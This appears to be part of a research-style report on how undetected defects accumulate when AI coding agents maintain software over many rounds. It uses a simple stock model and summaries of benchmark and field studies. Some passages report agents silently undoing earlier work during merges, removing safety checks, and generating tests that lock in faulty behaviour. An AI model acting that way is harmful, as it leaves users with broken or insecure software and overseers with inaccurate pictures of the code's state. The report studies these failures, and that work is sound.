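| Cycles | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.02 | *s* = 0.05 | *s* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 33 | 20 | 6 |
| 100 | 100 | 47 | 22 | 6 |
| 200 | 200 | 54 | 22 | 6 |
| Final level | None | 56 | 22 | 6 |

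The number stops rising when as many defects leave the stock as enter it. Setting *H*(next) equal to *H* gives the final level:

```text
mr / (s(1 - r))
```

Each cycle, ten new patches introduce one defect, and repairs of earlier defects bring the total to about 1.11. With *s* = 0.02, each defect stays hidden for 50 cycles on average, so about 56 (1.11 × 50) are hidden at any time.

Once the number of hidden defects has levelled off, about 1.11 defects also surface per cycle, whatever the value of *s*. A program with 56 hidden defects therefore produces as many bug reports per cycle as one with 6. Like the revert rate discussed earlier, the number of reports can stay flat whether the situation is good or bad.

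The stock levels off only if *s* is above 0 and *r* is below 1. If *r* = 1, repairs add as many defects as they remove, and the stock grows by ten per cycle. If *r* is above 1, repairs add more than they remove, and growth accelerates. One patch can break several things, so an average of more than one defect per patch is possible, but the rates of wrong patches measured so far are well below that.

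### Which number matters most

Near these values, halving *m*, halving *r* or doubling *s* would each roughly halve the final level. But *s* has the widest plausible range. The estimates of wrong patches in the first table differ by a factor of five, but the time a defect takes to surface can vary much more. A defect that crashes the program on a common input may surface at once, while one that gives the wrong answer only for the year 2100 may stay hidden for decades.

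The value of *s* matters little at first. After ten cycles, the program has 9 hidden defects with *s* = 0.02 and 5 with *s* = 0.2. After 200 cycles, it has 54 and 6, respectively. A short trial can therefore show how quickly patches introduce defects without showing where the number will level off.

Defects also differ in how easily they surface. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) assumes, in line with engineering experience, that many faults rarely cause failures and only a few do so often. Suppose half of all new defects have a 20% chance of surfacing in each cycle and the other half have a 2% chance. The final level is then about 31, compared with 10 if every defect had the average chance of 11%. It is higher because the defects with a 2% chance remain much longer, and they make up about nine in ten of those left.

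Producing more patches can both introduce more defects and make each one less likely to be noticed. If a team doubles its patches per cycle and this halves its chance of noticing each defect, the final level of hidden defects quadruples, even though the patches are no worse.

### How often human fixes are wrong

Human developers also introduce defects when they fix bugs. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, studied fixes in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and had affected users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, 39% were incorrect. Developers who had never worked on the affected files made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

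These rates are as high as many of those reported for language models, but the comparison is rough. Fixing operating-system bugs that remain at release is probably harder than most benchmark tasks, and the study counted only errors that had already surfaced.

*An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) reports a lower figure for fixes to earlier mistakes. Of 1,542 commits (recorded code changes) that fixed regressions in Linux, 60 (3.9%) introduced another recorded regression. The true share was probably higher, because this count leaves out incomplete fixes and regressions that nobody reported or traced.

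One chain of regressions began with a crash in the code for Intel graphics chips. The fix limited memory access to a valid range on two chipsets, but it failed to detect the right size on a third. The fix for that caused another regression. The main developer said he wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". It took 290 days to resolve all three bugs.

All the chains Xiao and colleagues found were short, with two to four bugs each. The stock model predicts short chains when *r* is well below 1, although a chain also looks short if nobody has noticed its next bug. The time to discovery varied widely. In 32 of the 100 chains, the first and last bugs appeared in the same major version of Linux, but in 13 they were at least four major versions apart.

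### Imperfect debugging and Lehman's laws

Engineers have long used similar models to predict how often a program will fail. Early models assumed that every repair removed a fault and added none. *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020) explains that researchers found this unrealistic, mainly because people do the debugging, so they introduced models of "imperfect debugging".

One model, named after Yamada, assumes that new faults appear at a constant rate and that each existing fault has a fixed chance of being found. The number of remaining faults then approaches the rate at which new faults appear divided by the rate at which each is found. If a program gains one fault a month and testers find 10% of the remaining faults each month, it ends up with about ten, however many it had at the start. The stock model gives the same result if we ignore the defects added by repairs.

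*New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019) gives each repair a probability *p* of removing the fault and a probability *r* of introducing a new one, so the benefit of each repair depends on *p* − *r*. The stock model uses 1 − *r*, which sets *p* to 1. It can do this because its *r* already includes whatever an incomplete fix leaves behind.

Lehman's laws, which Lehman and Belady began formulating in 1974, describe how software used for real-world purposes changes over long periods. They hold, among other things, that such software must keep changing to stay useful, that it keeps growing, and that its quality appears to decline unless someone maintains it.

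Evidence is mixed for the law of declining quality, which might seem to predict a steady build-up of defects. In *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011) tested all eight laws of software evolution on 705 releases of nine open-source programs. Only continuing change and continuing growth held for every program. The other six, including declining quality, failed for some programs or gave results that depended on how the researchers measured them.

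In the stock model, the confirmed law of continuing change means that *m* does not fall to zero, so new patches keep adding defects. The other confirmed law, continuing growth, means that a rising number of defects does not by itself show declining quality, because the program may also have more code and features.

*Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, Ramil and colleagues, 1997) describes software development as a process with feedback at many levels, which is a reason to doubt that *r* and *s* would stay constant for hundreds of cycles. For example, a team that receives more complaints may test more carefully, which would lower *r* and raise *s*. Without reviewers, some of this feedback would disappear unless the tools supplied it.

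### Tests that preserve defects

Tests generated from a faulty program can make its defects harder to remove if they stay in the test suite. For example, after a tool has accepted the leap-year patch that deletes the century check, a generated test might include this line:

```python
assert is_leap(1900) == True
```

The test passes, so nothing looks wrong. It fails when someone corrects the function, and an unattended repair tool may then undo the correction.

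Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens with artificial faults:

1. They took 145 merged pull requests from three Python projects: SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They made 60,780 faulty versions by small edits, such as changing an operator or a constant.
2. They kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but that a language model could detect with a test when it was shown the correct code.
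3. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, and asked for a test of the changed lines. The model could revise the test over up to six turns to make it pass.
4. They ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code.

| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the faulty code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
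| Passes only on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Same result on both | 80.5% | 89.2% | 78.4% |

In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The generated test passed only if the call raised that error.

The tests in the second row would have revealed the fault, but test generators normally discard or rewrite tests that fail on the code they are given. This explains part of the gap between the first two rows. The other cause is that a language model tends to use existing code as a guide to what the code should do. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that a model was worse at recognising a correct expected result when shown buggy code. In one case, it rejected the correct result in favour of the value it derived from the code.

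Charoosaei and colleagues then followed 2,480 of the faults through as many as 49 later pull requests. Each fault had a test that passed only on the faulty code, and 83% to 91% of these tests still did so at the end. In nearly all the other cases, a later change had rewritten the faulty code.

The same study also put up to 24 faults into one program, each with its own test, in a stress test it calls deliberately adverse. The other faults changed a test's result in at most 0.4% of runs. A program can therefore contain many defects that do not expose each other.

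If some tests preserve defects permanently, the number of hidden defects in the stock model never levels off. With *m* = 10, *r* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.02, if tests lock in 10% of new defects and the repair tool always treats the tests as correct, the locked-in defects increase by about 11 every 100 cycles. This is a worst case, because later rewrites would remove some of them and a good tool would sometimes detect that a test was wrong.

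The experiment used small artificial faults and an inexpensive language model that had no specification to work from. Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that developers check the expected results against the specification or the description of the change.

### Errors shared by the writer and the checker

Without human reviewers, a language model might check its own patches, although it can put the same mistake into a patch and its test.

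Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied this with five language models and three collections of Python tasks. They had each model write ten solutions per task and kept only the faulty ones that passed at least half of the reference tests. They then had the model write tests both in the conversation where it had written the faulty code and in a new one containing only the task description.

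Tests that models wrote after seeing the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. All five models did better without the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points. Asking them to reason step by step about the code did not close the gap. Neither the number of tests nor the amount of code they ran explained the difference.

Adding the task description to the code helped very little, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the code when they had it. Konstantinou and colleagues recommend keeping the two steps separate, but even then the tests missed three quarters of the faults. Some of these misses may also be shared errors, but the researchers had chosen faults hard to detect.

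In the stock model, suppose a tool corrects every defect its own tests reveal. If *r* starts at 0.1, tests that catch 14% of the defects reduce it to 0.086, and tests that catch 25% reduce it to 0.075. With *m* = 10 and *s* = 0.02, the final level falls from 56 to 47 in the first case and 41 in the second. Independent tests help more, but neither kind replaces other ways of finding defects.

Using the same language model to write patches and later search the program for bugs can also lower *s*, because the model may repeat the error that made a patch wrong and so miss the bug.

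### Code that relies on a defect

Old defects can be harder to repair because later code may depend on them. Suppose a program uses the faulty leap-year function to count days, so every count after February 1900 is one too high. An agent that notices wrong dates in a report might subtract one day in the report code. The report would then be correct, but only because the two errors cancel out. If someone later fixed the leap-year function, the report would be wrong by a day.

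A repair to old code may therefore leave more defects than a new patch does. If *q* is the average number of defects left by repairs and *r* the number left by new patches, the final level becomes

```text
mr / (s(1 - q))
```

With *r* still at 0.1, raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the final level from 56 to 100. If *q* reaches 1, the stock keeps growing even if new patches are as good as before. Whether the stock levels off therefore depends on the quality of repairs to existing defects, and the overfitting rate of new patches affects only how high it gets.

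### What removes hidden defects

Hidden defects can be exposed by failures in use or by new tests. In the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, the projects' own later tests caught 36% of the faults in SciPy, 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit. The researchers followed the faults for a median of four to nine months, depending on the project, so the monthly rate was roughly 10% for SciPy and 1% for the other two. If a maintenance cycle lasted a month, tests alone would put *s* between about 0.01 and 0.1, and user reports would raise it.

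Rewriting code can remove a defect that nobody has noticed. In the same experiment, later changes rewrote 9% to 17% of the faulty code, or very roughly 1% to 4% a month. If rewriting removed an extra 2% of hidden defects per cycle, the final level with *s* = 0.02 would fall from 56 to 26. However, the tests that required the old behaviour would remain and might lead a tool to restore the defect.

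Automatic checks can also include more than the tests written by the agent that wrote the patch. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a system in which one agent uses the software as a customer would, another tests each change without seeing how it works, and other companies' language models review the code. The system stops making changes if its quality measures decline. Over seven weeks, it merged more than 1,094 pull requests in two products, and its regression checks detected no regressions.

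This is one developer's report on his own system, and those checks could miss hidden defects. But one case in the report shows why the additional checks matter. All 38 unit tests passed, although the feature they were meant to test did not work at all. An agent could have discovered this by trying to use the feature, without knowing anything about the code.

Better language models could also recheck old code. Suppose that after 100 cycles with *s* = 0.02, when the program has 47 hidden defects, a new model raises *s* to 0.2. Ten cycles later, only about 11 hidden defects remain. In the first of those cycles, the number of defects that surface jumps from about one to nine, so the program would seem to be getting worse even though it has fewer hidden defects.

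But if the only remaining descriptions of the intended behaviour were the code and tests generated from that code, even a much better model might conclude that a defect was intentional.

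## What happened when agents maintained the same code over many rounds?

Agents that kept changing the same code usually broke some of it or made its structure worse. In the best-controlled experiment, agents scored over 80% when they started each task from the developers' code, but no higher than 38% when they built on their own earlier work. One developer reports that his agents merged more than a thousand changes without a detected regression, though people had to notice and undo some damage. None of the six studies in this section tracked overfitting patches directly.

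### Three kinds of decline

If an agent deletes the century check from the leap-year function, the tests reveal the regression only if one of them covers 1900; otherwise the defect stays hidden. An agent can also damage the program's structure without making any answer wrong, for example by pasting a copy of the rule into each file that needs it. Anyone who later changes the rule then has to find every copy.

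Regressions are the easiest of these to count. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran the developers' tests after each round of an agent's work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) used tests the agents never saw and also measured the code's structure. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured code structure in real projects.

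In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), Shukla, Joshi and Syed came closest to counting hidden defects, because they read and analysed the code for vulnerabilities. Roy, the developer of the Kitchen Loop, counts the regressions his own checks detect.

| Study | Who changed the code | Rounds | What it measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 12 models in four agent frameworks | 9 to 23 per project | Regressions and new features | Same tasks, starting from the developers' code |
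| Chen and colleagues | 20 models | Up to 20 | Regressions, some structure | Developers' code, for structure only |
| Orlanski and colleagues | 15 models | 3 to 8 per program | Hidden-test failures, structure | 473 human repositories, for structure only |
| Shukla and colleagues | GPT-4o | 10 | Vulnerabilities | Four kinds of prompt |
| He, Miller and colleagues | Developers using Cursor | Months of normal work | Warnings, complexity, duplication | 1,380 similar projects |
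| Roy | His own system of agents | 122 and 163 | Regressions his checks detect | None |

### Agents building on their own work

Deng and colleagues turned parts of the history of seven open-source projects into 98 tasks, called milestones. Each milestone groups related changes that the developers made, and the agent receives a written specification of what to build. The agent's code carries over from one milestone to the next. After each milestone, the researchers copy the code and run the developers' tests on the copy. On average, 17 of these tests check new behaviour and 6,218 check behaviour that should stay the same.

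As a control, agents also attempted each milestone separately, starting from the developers' code. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% this way but 21.1% when it built on its own code. The low score therefore came from doing the milestones in sequence rather than from the difficulty of each one.

The score combines two measures:

```text
recall    = new tests fixed / new tests required
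precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)
score     = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

This score can be low even when most of the program still works. Suppose an agent makes all 17 new tests pass but breaks 62 (1%) of the 6,218 others. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 18/80 (22.5%), so its score is about 37%.

Orlanski and colleagues mistakenly describe the fall from 80% to 38% as a fall in pass rates. Those figures are scores, and the share of milestones that passed every test was much lower. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share, at 13.4%. Most of the milestones that agents completed came early in a project.

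Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands framework scored highest, at 38.0%, with an average recall of 55% and precision of 37%. One of the researchers works at OpenHands. As a project went on, the agents made new tests pass at a nearly steady rate, but they also broke old behaviour.

To see why, Deng and colleagues looked at Claude Opus 4.6's runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's own framework, and followed each test that went from passing to failing until it passed again or the run ended. A single early mistake could affect the rest of the project. In the later milestones, an increasing share of the failures came from earlier mistakes, and some tests could no longer run at all.

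Another Claude model then compared the agent's code with the developers' code to classify the original mistakes. It attributed about 57% of the recorded failures to faulty logic and the rest to missing parts or unnecessary changes.

The control does not rule out that part of the gap comes from working in one long session rather than from the state of the code. When an agent does the milestones in sequence, the framework has to summarise or drop earlier parts of the session, while an agent doing separate milestones starts each one afresh.

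The number of steps the agents took suggests that the code mattered, though. In the first half of a project, they typically needed fewer steps per milestone than when they worked on the same milestones separately, probably because they already knew the code. They needed more steps later, as errors accumulated.

Within each framework, models that read and searched the code more tended to score higher. Moderate testing was also associated with higher scores, while the worst results came from agents that repeatedly edited the same files and rarely ran tests. These are only correlations, and better models may simply have better habits.

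### Do regressions become more frequent?

The usual summary of SWE-CI is that regressions become more frequent but smaller as rounds go on. The evidence for either trend is weak.

Chen and colleagues took 100 pairs of versions from Python projects. The two versions in a pair were on average 233 days and 71 commits apart, and the agents had up to 20 rounds to bring the older one up to the newer one. In each round, an agent called the Architect read the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements, and a second agent, the Programmer, changed the code to meet them. Neither agent was allowed to run the tests, so the benchmark software ran them after each round.

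The main score depends on how far the number of passing tests has moved towards the target. If 400 tests pass at the start and 500 pass in the newer version, a round that ends with 450 scores 0.5. The agent could get that score by fixing 50 tests, or by fixing 60 and breaking 10, so the researchers counted regressions separately.

Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without ever causing a regression. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so on more than half.

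Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, and each regression tended to affect a smaller share of tests for 11 of the 20. Neither count is good evidence of a general pattern. If each model's trend were a coin toss, at least 12 of 20 models would show more frequent regressions about 25% of the time, and at least 11 would show smaller ones about 41% of the time.

Late rounds also contain more of the hard requirements, because models make most of their progress in the first four rounds and the strongest ones finish early. Chen and colleagues suggest that models then resort to trial and error. This could make regressions more frequent even if the code were in perfect condition.

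Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and the gains were larger for models released in 2026. When the score gave more weight to late rounds, models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell in the ranking, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but the Claude Opus models led throughout.

We can learn little about hidden defects from this benchmark. When an agent breaks a test, the Architect can see the failure in the next round and ask for a repair, but an overfitting patch passes the tests, so there is no failure for the Architect to see.

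### Extending a program without seeing the tests

SlopCodeBench, by Orlanski and colleagues, has 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. The agent writes a program for a problem's first checkpoint and then extends it to meet each new specification. It keeps its code but not its earlier conversation. The benchmark withholds the test results from the agent, so a mistake can stay in the code without the agent learning of it.

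In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python. The second must also handle JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds in assumptions about Python throughout the program has to rewrite much of it later.

No agent passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5, which did best, passed all the tests for the new requirements at 55 checkpoints (28.1%), but it also passed all the tests from earlier checkpoints at only 29 (14.8%). At the other 26, it failed at least one earlier test.

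The researchers call the older tests regression tests, but a failure does not always mean that the agent broke something, because the behaviour may have been wrong from the start. In that case, the defect had survived at least one round in which the agent read and extended the code.

Core tests cover behaviour stated in the specification. Across all models, the share of checkpoints that passed their core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled.

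The later checkpoints may simply be harder, so we can't attribute this fall to the agents' earlier code. Orlanski and colleagues never replaced an agent's code with a clean version, because that would remove the effects of the agent's earlier design decisions. But a second group of agents working from clean code, like the one in Deng and colleagues' experiment, would have shown how large those effects were.

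### Complexity and duplication

Orlanski and colleagues also measured two kinds of structural decline. One, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a known wasteful pattern. The other, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions:

```text
mass    = complexity × √(lines of code)
erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
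```

Complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, and each `if` or loop adds to it. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 12 and four 16-line functions, each with a complexity of 3. The large function has a mass of 120 and the small ones have 12 each, so erosion is 120/168, or 71%. Splitting the large function into parts with a complexity of 10 or less reduces erosion to zero.

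Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own loop, which repeated nearly identical code for seven options.

The researchers compared the agents' programs with 473 open-source Python repositories:

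| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Erosion rose over time | 77% of runs | 53% of repositories |

Per step, erosion grew about five times as fast in the agents' programs as in people's. However, an agent's step added a whole new set of requirements to a young program, while a step for people was the interval between sampled commits, often in a mature project. The difference in average erosion is therefore better evidence than the difference in speed. The researchers also based some of their patterns of wasteful code on popular social media complaints. If many of those complaints were about AI, the patterns may be biased in favour of human code.

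Structure could improve without making the program more correct. For three models, the researchers tried a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid:

| Model | Average erosion | With the quality prompt | Checkpoints passing every test | With the quality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64% | 42% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 28% | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 21% | 14.8% | 9.2% |

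With this prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote code with less erosion than the average human repository, but neither passed more checkpoints, so measuring structure is a poor substitute for checking behaviour. The structure of GPT-5.4's code improved from the first checkpoint to the last. The other two models' code started out better but still declined.

Results from SWE-CI also depend on the measure. On tasks the agents solved, 15 of the 20 models scored better than the developers on Pylint, which checks things like naming and line length, but all 20 scored worse on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity. The agents also changed fewer lines than the developers did. Chen and colleagues think the developers used the extra lines to organise the code better.

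### Projects that adopted Cursor

Real projects show a similar decline in structure, though people were directing the work. He, Miller and colleagues studied 806 GitHub projects that started using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. They dated adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file and compared each project's changes over time with those in 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor.

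In the first month, the adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this effect disappeared after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and these increases lasted. Larger programs usually have more warnings, but complexity still rose when the researchers accounted for the pace of development.

The researchers' statistical model suggests that the added warnings and complexity later slowed the projects down. This could partly explain why the early gain in speed did not last.

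These figures do not measure overfitting or unattended maintenance. A warning may point to a harmless habit, and a developer who uses Cursor can inspect and correct each change. It is less clear how much independent review the code received, since at least a quarter of the projects had no more than one contributor and so had nobody else to review the work.

Orlanski and colleagues found a much smaller change in a broader set of projects. They compared commits from before and after January 2024 in 321 of their human repositories, as a rough test of how code changed once AI assistance became common. Typical erosion rose by 1.4 percentage points, and 59% of the repositories were more eroded afterwards. Code often becomes more complicated as it ages, so AI may not explain even that increase.

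### Repeated rewriting and security

Shukla and colleagues removed people from the process entirely. They chose ten short C and Java programs for security-critical jobs, such as storing passwords, and checked that they had no known vulnerabilities. GPT-4o then rewrote each program ten times, starting each time from its previous answer. The researchers did this with each of four kinds of prompt, which produced 400 versions.

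They examined each version with static analysers and by hand. Versions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. Every program started with none, so the number could not fall at first, but that does not explain why it kept rising.

The prompt made a large difference:

| What the prompt asked for | Distinct vulnerabilities found | Average per program |
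|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 15.8 |
| Better performance | 124 | 12.4 |
| General improvement | 67 | 6.7 |
| Better security | 38 | 3.8 |

In the first round on one program, the model removed a check on memory limits to make the code faster. By the seventh round, it had written its own memory manager, which could use memory after releasing it. Even when the prompt asked for better security, the model sometimes replaced standard encryption functions with faulty ones of its own.

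On average, a 10% increase in code complexity was associated with about 14% more vulnerabilities. Requests for new features probably increased both, so this does not show that simplifying the code would have removed the vulnerabilities.

The experiment is a worst case. The model had to make a change to the code in every round, even when none was needed, and no test or reviewer could reject the result. The model, GPT-4o, is also much older than those in the benchmarks above. A maintenance system would normally reject at least the changes that fail its tests, but ordinary tests would probably have missed many of these vulnerabilities.

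### The Kitchen Loop's record

Roy reports the best results over many rounds. His system ran for 122 rounds on software for automated cryptocurrency trading and 163 on a service that looks for market signals. For the trading software, the regression check runs sample trading strategies on a local copy of a blockchain and verifies that account balances change as expected.

Some measures improved over time. The trading software's unit tests grew from about 6,400 to 10,913, and the share of market signals that passed an automatic comparison with outside data rose from 76% to 100%.

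The system also corrected some of its own incomplete fixes. One component froze while connecting to a data source, so an agent put a five-second limit on one step of the connection. In the next round, an agent tried the component again and found that it still froze because the program got stuck before reaching that step. A second fix applied the limit to the whole process.

A report of no detected regressions means little for the parts of the product that the checks could not reach. From round 53 to round 74, the trading software's sample strategies ran without a key they needed to reach blockchain data, which Roy describes as about 20 rounds of "blind" testing. On the signal service, the system tested an outdated copy of the code for at least five rounds, so newly merged fixes went untested.

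From round 55 to round 70, the agents using the trading software found no new bugs, but a more thorough search in rounds 72 to 89 found serious ones. For example, the code for selling one kind of token assumed a one-to-one exchange rate, although the token traded at a discount of about 19%. Ordinary sales would have failed. Roy does not say when this bug entered the code, so it may be older than the system.

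Quality checks can also overfit. To test the checks on the signal service, the system planted false or outdated signals among the real ones. For more than 70 rounds, the checks caught only a third of the planted signals that were true but stale. The rate reached 100% after the system added fixed rules, including lists of stale stories. If the planted signals stayed the same, such rules could catch all of them and still miss new ones.

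People also remained involved, normally for 30 to 60 minutes a week according to Roy, and longer when something went wrong. The most common problem came from combining two changes to the same code. The model doing this sometimes silently undid earlier work, and a person had to notice the regression and reverse the change. The total of zero detected regressions excludes any that the automatic check missed.

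Roy had no comparison group, but the orchestration and trading software are both public, so others could repeat some of the checks. The case shows that agents can keep a product passing its own checks for several weeks with a little human help.

### Following the overfitting patches themselves

None of these six studies tracks known overfitting patches through many unreviewed rounds. Deng and colleagues track individual failures, but only after a previously passing test fails. An overfitting patch breaks none of the tests in use, so their tracking would never start.

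SlopCodeBench comes closer, because its hidden tests stay in use at every later checkpoint and could show how long a defect survives when the agent doesn't know about it. However, the main results are counts of passing checkpoints, not defect lifetimes. Charoosaei and colleagues did measure lifetimes, but only for artificial faults.

A direct experiment could start with a patch that passes the project's tests but fails held-out tests. Researchers would make two copies of the project, one with the wrong patch and one with a correct patch, and have agents do the same series of later tasks on each. After each round, the researchers would run the held-out tests on both copies without telling the agents the results.

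The number of rounds before the wrong patch disappeared would help estimate *s*, the chance of a defect surfacing in the stock model. Extra failures in the copy with the wrong patch would show whether later code depended on the defect. The researchers would need many patches and repeated runs, because agents can make different choices even when starting from the same code. The experiment could still be affordable, since a full run of SWE-Milestone costs about $500 with a model such as Claude Opus 4.5.
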